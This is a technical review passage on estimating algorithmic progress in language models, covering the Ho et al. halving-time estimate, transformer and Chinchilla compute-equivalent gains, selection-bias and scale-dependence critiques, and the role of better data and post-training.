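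The share for algorithms is smaller for the later pairs. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason is that spending on compute rose sharply around 2018 and outpaced algorithmic progress. They also considered whether algorithmic progress had slowed, either in general or because nothing after the transformer was as important, but found this less convincing because their cutoff test showed no slowdown after 2018. The table can't show which explanation is right because the equation behind it assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, algorithms would get a small share of the improvement from the transformer to GPT-2, because GPT-2 came out only a year later and was trained on much more data.

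### A simpler tally of effective compute

Ho and colleagues also compared the contributions in units of compute. They started in 2014, the year of the earliest model in their data with known training compute. If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, it halves about 14 times in the nine years to 2023, which amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms.

The 2024 paper relies on an earlier estimate that physical training compute had doubled roughly every six months. Its text puts the growth since 2014 at about a million-fold, but the chart in the conference version shows 17 million-fold. A doubling time of exactly six months would give only about 260,000-fold. With the million-fold figure, effective compute grew 22 billion-fold.

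The two gains multiply, so we have to compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, compute accounts for 58% of the growth using the million-fold figure and 62% using the 17 million-fold figure. Ho and colleagues put compute's share at slightly under two-thirds.

This result is sensitive to the halving time. A million-fold increase in compute outweighs the contribution from algorithms only if the halving time is longer than about 5.4 months. The central estimates of 6.1 and 7.5 months are both longer than that, but the 90% interval for the combined estimate runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months. At 22.5 months, algorithms would have contributed only a 28-fold gain, and compute would account for about 80% of the growth.

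Ho and colleagues call the tally naive and give several reasons for caution:

- No comparison in their data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. They add that one would hardly expect to find one, because early researchers probably didn't train language models with very large amounts of compute.
- Some innovations, such as particular tokenisers or training settings, may stop helping as models grow.
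- Recent innovations may bring little or no benefit in small models. Older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales.

They therefore don't claim that modern methods could make a tiny model match a much larger old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tested the 22,000-fold figure experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that much of the gain depends on scale.

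Ho and colleagues say that the Shapley analysis "weakly" supports the tally. Both give scaling the larger share, but the size of that share can differ quite a lot for the same change. In the worked example, physical compute grows 10,000-fold, and six years of gains in data efficiency are equivalent to having about 2,000 times as much data. Algorithms account for 45% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, but only 29% of the fall in perplexity.

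The gap arises because all the algorithmic progress in the example improves data efficiency, and data has a much smaller exponent than parameters. A 2,000-fold gain in data efficiency lowers the loss much less than a 2,000-fold gain in parameter efficiency would. If the same gain were in parameter efficiency, the Shapley share for algorithms would be 50%. The fit barely determines how algorithmic progress divides between parameters and data, so the Shapley shares are less reliable than the halving time.

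### The transformer and the Chinchilla allocation

Ho and colleagues measured the effects of the transformer and the Chinchilla allocation separately. Neither is a factor in the Shapley analysis, so their gains can't be added to or subtracted from the shares in the table.

To estimate the transformer's contribution, the paper multiplies both error terms in the fitted equation by an extra number between 0 and 1 if the model is a transformer. It fits this version to 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks. The transformer lowers the predicted loss by 4.6% in the preprint and by 5.4% in the conference version. The paper then calculates how much more compute a model without the transformer would need to reach the same loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so matching a reduction of about 5% takes several times as much compute.

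"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws, rather than its dataset of language models, to estimate the gain from the Chinchilla allocation of compute between model size and training data. It calculates the lowest loss that the Kaplan law allows for a given compute budget, then the compute that the Chinchilla law needs to reach that loss. The estimated gain is the original budget divided by this second amount.

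The table gives both compute-equivalent gains. The last column converts them to months of algorithmic progress, at eight months per doubling.

| Innovation | Version | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Preprint | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3–45.7) | 23 (14–44) |
| Transformer | Conference | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3–34.5) | 26 (17–41) |
| Chinchilla allocation | Preprint | 1.75–4 | 6–16 |
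| Chinchilla allocation | Conference | 1.25–1.6 | 3–5 |

The transformer was thus worth about two years of average progress. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues put this at 23% of all the gains from algorithms over nine years. That percentage is rough, because it compares a gain from the modified equation with a total based on the original ones. The modified equation's central coefficients imply a halving time of about three months, compared with six for the original, even though one would expect the modified equation to leave less progress for time to explain.

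The estimates of 7.2 and 9.6 are for a budget of 10^25 operations. At 10^22 operations they are slightly lower, at 6.6 and 8.4. The modified equation gives transformers the same exponents as other models, so their estimated advantage cannot grow much with scale. Three of the other equations in the conference version gave notably larger gains for the transformer.

Ho and colleagues also give two reasons why the transformer's gain could be larger than they estimated. Transformers may use long contexts better than recurrent networks, and the analysis doesn't control for context length. The transformer may also have made it possible to use very large amounts of compute productively, in which case some of the improvement attributed to scaling depended on the transformer.

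In the ranges for the Chinchilla allocation, the lower figure is for models trained with as much compute as GPT-2, and the higher one is for models on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The ranges are not uncertainty intervals. Ho and colleagues stopped at PaLM because the developers of larger models such as GPT-4 probably already knew about the better allocation. GPT-3 and PaLM used only 1.7 and 1.44 training tokens per parameter, so the Kaplan allocation describes earlier practice fairly well.

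Ho and colleagues don't say why the Chinchilla gain is so much smaller in the conference version. Their corrections to the benchmark data can't explain it, since the calculation doesn't use those data. Epoch AI's summary of the paper still equates the Chinchilla allocation with 8 to 16 months of progress, about three times the revised estimate. That range corresponds to the two- to four-fold gain in the preprint's introduction.

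## Tests since 2025 of selection bias, dependence on scale and better data

The halving time of about eight months comes from published results, in which algorithms, compute and data all changed together. Since 2025, researchers have examined how this could distort the estimate and have trained old and new designs side by side to measure the gains directly.

### Selection bias

Ho and colleagues' equation leaves out differences between developers at any given date. The estimated average rate could still be correct if developers with better algorithms trained on as much data as everyone else, but Whitfill argues that this is unlikely because developers decide how large a training run to do after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

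The effect could go either way. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, but a company with better algorithms may be able to beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more.

Whitfill works through a simplified case in which only training data limits the loss:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here ε is how far a developer's data efficiency is above or below that year's average. The fit omits ε because it can't be observed. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use larger datasets, the fit attributes part of the algorithms' effect to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too low. If those developers tend to use smaller datasets, the estimated rate is too high.

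To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and publication years from the 2024 data and generated artificial losses with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he warns against taking the exact size of the bias seriously.

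There is weak evidence that the true rate is lower than the estimate. If selection bias fully explains why controlled experiments give a β nine times the preprint's, the preprint overstates progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Selection would also have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. By his formula, a developer with ten times as much data as a rival in the same year would have to use each token about one-eighth as efficiently.

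Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, which would remove the bias.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find out which innovations could account for the 22,000-fold gain estimated in the 2024 Epoch paper. Neil Thompson co-wrote both papers. Gundlach and colleagues published theirs in November 2025 and changed many of the numbers in a 2026 revision. The figures here are from the revision unless stated otherwise.

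They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. After retuning the learning rate, they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Most of the gains were small:

- A newer activation function, SwiGLU, gave a 1.17-fold gain.
- Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the position of each token, gave 1.44-fold over the original transformer's method.
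- AdamW, now a standard optimiser, gave 1.67-fold over a simpler one.
- Normalising the numbers inside the network before each attention step instead of after it gave 1.87-fold.
- Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

The gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the modern transformer's advantage was only 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55-fold. The modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping parts one at a time therefore makes each one look more important than it is.

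The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give a 2.7-fold figure, much closer to the prediction.

Small experiments can also miss innovations that only help large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested some innovations that they expected to help at any scale and others that they expected to need more compute, all at two small scales. The first group gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The second made the smaller models worse but did about as well as the baseline in the larger ones. Josephson, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that their classification relied partly on earlier literature instead of tests at many scales.

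### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text. They fitted this equation to the best loss at each amount of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the irreducible loss. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM therefore more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The two transformers have similar exponents, which suggests that the newer components help about equally at every scale.

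The gain from the Chinchilla allocation also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Kaplan and Chinchilla equations, without new training runs. The two allocations perform almost equally well at around 10^19 operations, but Chinchilla's advantage grows in larger runs.

The total gain is 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the assumed size of leading models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers with the Kaplan allocation contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla allocation another 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, including an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token.

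| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain over an LSTM in small models | 6.28-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Prediction from multiplying separate gains | 16.66-fold | 21.7-fold |
| Total gain at 2023 compute | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold |
| Remaining gap to 22,000-fold | 3.2-fold | 6.5-fold |

Better data, better tokenisers and many small untested innovations could help explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap, but the total is too uncertain to show that anything is missing. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude.

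To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes 22,000. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first test is more informative because its curves still pass close to the data. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in both tests.

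Their LSTM may also not be the best possible. They tuned its learning rate and found that a two-layer version did worse, but acknowledge that a more thorough search could improve how it scales. Researchers took years to work out how to scale transformers well.

The smaller factors are uncertain too. The Chinchilla calculation uses the original published coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues found inaccurate. With their refitted coefficients, the gain at 2023 compute would be about 2.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold. Mixture-of-experts models may give more than a twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and another of 20-fold at 10^20, both growing with scale. Gundlach and colleagues say that improved ways of scaling these models came too late for the period they studied.

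### Measured progress depends on the reference

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute, its efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow by 63% a year. Its advantage over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, would stay at twofold. The growing gap with LSTMs would be real, even though nobody had invented a better algorithm.

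One way to avoid this problem is to keep compute fixed. Using the first version's numbers, Forethought notes that the total gain by 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 operations. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of about 13 months. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets about 18 months. Most of the gain comes from one change, the switch to transformers, so neither figure describes a steady trend.

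Gundlach compared this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The training data and approximate model size stay the same. He estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.58-fold a year he calculates from the experiments. The rates agree partly because he spreads the speedrun's gains over 2019 to 2026, although the competition began only in 2024. He does this because the starting model resembles GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023 alone, his speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, compared with 2.85-fold from the experiments. He thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations, and that some of the speedrun's tricks wouldn't work in larger models.

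Scale-dependent innovations also make it harder to divide credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose extra compute alone lowers perplexity by 20 points and a new design alone doesn't lower it, but the two together lower it by 30. With two factors, the Shapley rule splits the additional 10 points from combining them equally, so compute gets 25 points and the design gets 5. The equal split is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't measure which factor mattered more.

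Ho and colleagues' Shapley analysis can't isolate such a joint gain. It doesn't treat the transformer as a factor, and in its equation, algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by the same amount at every scale. Since newer models also tend to be larger, the fit could attribute part of the joint gain to the publication date, and therefore to algorithms. It could also attribute part to the benefit of more parameters and data.

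### The debate over the eight-month figure

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concluded from these experiments that the eight-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact" of Epoch's method. He imagines that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. A comparison with LSTMs would then show another tenfold gain even if nobody had improved the algorithms in between. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla allocation, add up to a less than tenfold gain, or about 30% a year.

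Byrnes's example explains why a comparison with LSTMs can mislead, but Ho and colleagues did not measure every model against an LSTM. If newer transformers were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, a good enough fit should be able to detect that. But date and compute are closely correlated, and Ho and colleagues' preferred equation uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so some of the transformer's growing advantage could appear as progress over time. The evidence for a bias of unknown size is clearer than the evidence for Byrnes's "mostly".

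Later in February 2026, in an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted much of the criticism of his own paper. He called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that much of the measured gain could come from using a few scale-dependent innovations with more compute. But he was wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, particularly because the dependence on scale could change at larger scales.

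Ho also thought that scale-dependence couldn't explain everything. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily. He still considered a several-fold gain each year plausible, because different methods had produced broadly similar estimates.

Another objection is that multiplying gains from different periods to get a total such as 22,000-fold assumes that each improvement still helps later models. Transformers and the Chinchilla allocation help more as models grow, but Ho and colleagues warned that other improvements may stop helping. A better method for one benchmark also may not help with the tasks that matter a few years later. If so, the total overstates how much improvements since 2014 have reduced the compute a current model needs.

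### Better data

Ho and colleagues count better training data as algorithmic progress, so their estimate of total algorithmic progress could be largely right even if new architectures contributed little. Beren Millidge argued from experience in the field, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data had a far greater effect than most recent changes to architectures and optimisers.

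Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with one publicly known model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

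Over the six years, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold (1.51-fold a year) and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). When Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains in compute efficiency overlap considerably, so the credit for data again depends on what else has already changed.

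The result may not hold for larger models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and benefit more from careful filtering, while large models may do better with more data of lower average quality. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test with small models can't measure.

The choice of benchmark matters as well. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse on the benchmarks than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that much of the Pile's text doesn't help with everyday English multiple-choice questions. The datasets could rank differently on a benchmark about law or programming.

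Gundlach is less convinced that data quality accounts for most of the progress. Later replications matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, with several times less training. He attributes only a 2- to 4-fold gain to higher-quality text and the rest to better use of data, such as choosing a suitable dataset size and avoiding repeated passes through the same text. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

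None of these results directly shows how much of the progress in the 2024 estimate came from better data. That estimate uses perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Training data similar to the test text can lower that perplexity a lot, as the experiment with added Wikipedia text showed, but data selected to improve answers to exam questions may hardly affect it.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes training compute harder to account for. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have been made. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models in 2024, but researchers studying recent models can't always identify them.

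### What perplexity misses

After a model has learned to predict text, developers now improve its abilities with further methods, together called post-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, which can train it to reason at length before answering. A model can become much better at mathematics this way without getting better at predicting Wikipedia articles.

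Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 analysis that found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment leaves out.

Newer estimates therefore use benchmark scores instead of perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale, so that models tested on different ones can be compared. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of ability. This minimum fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across the levels, but Ho lists the median of the same analysis as 16-fold. Developers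 can train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that better algorithms and data, including post-training, raised training efficiency about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year. At these central figures, better algorithms and data would account for about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, whereas physical compute had the larger share in the 2024 tally. Across Ho's interval, the share from algorithms and data ranges from 30% to 71%. The calculation assumes that the gains from algorithms and compute are separable.

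That assumption may fail for post-training too. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and that small models seem to stop improving sooner than large ones. This suggests that the benefits of reinforcement learning depend on scale, but no one has published a curve relating its compute-equivalent gain to compute, like the one Gundlach and colleagues published for the transformer. Developers also disclose little about their post-training compute, so outside researchers can't reliably estimate the rate of progress in post-training.
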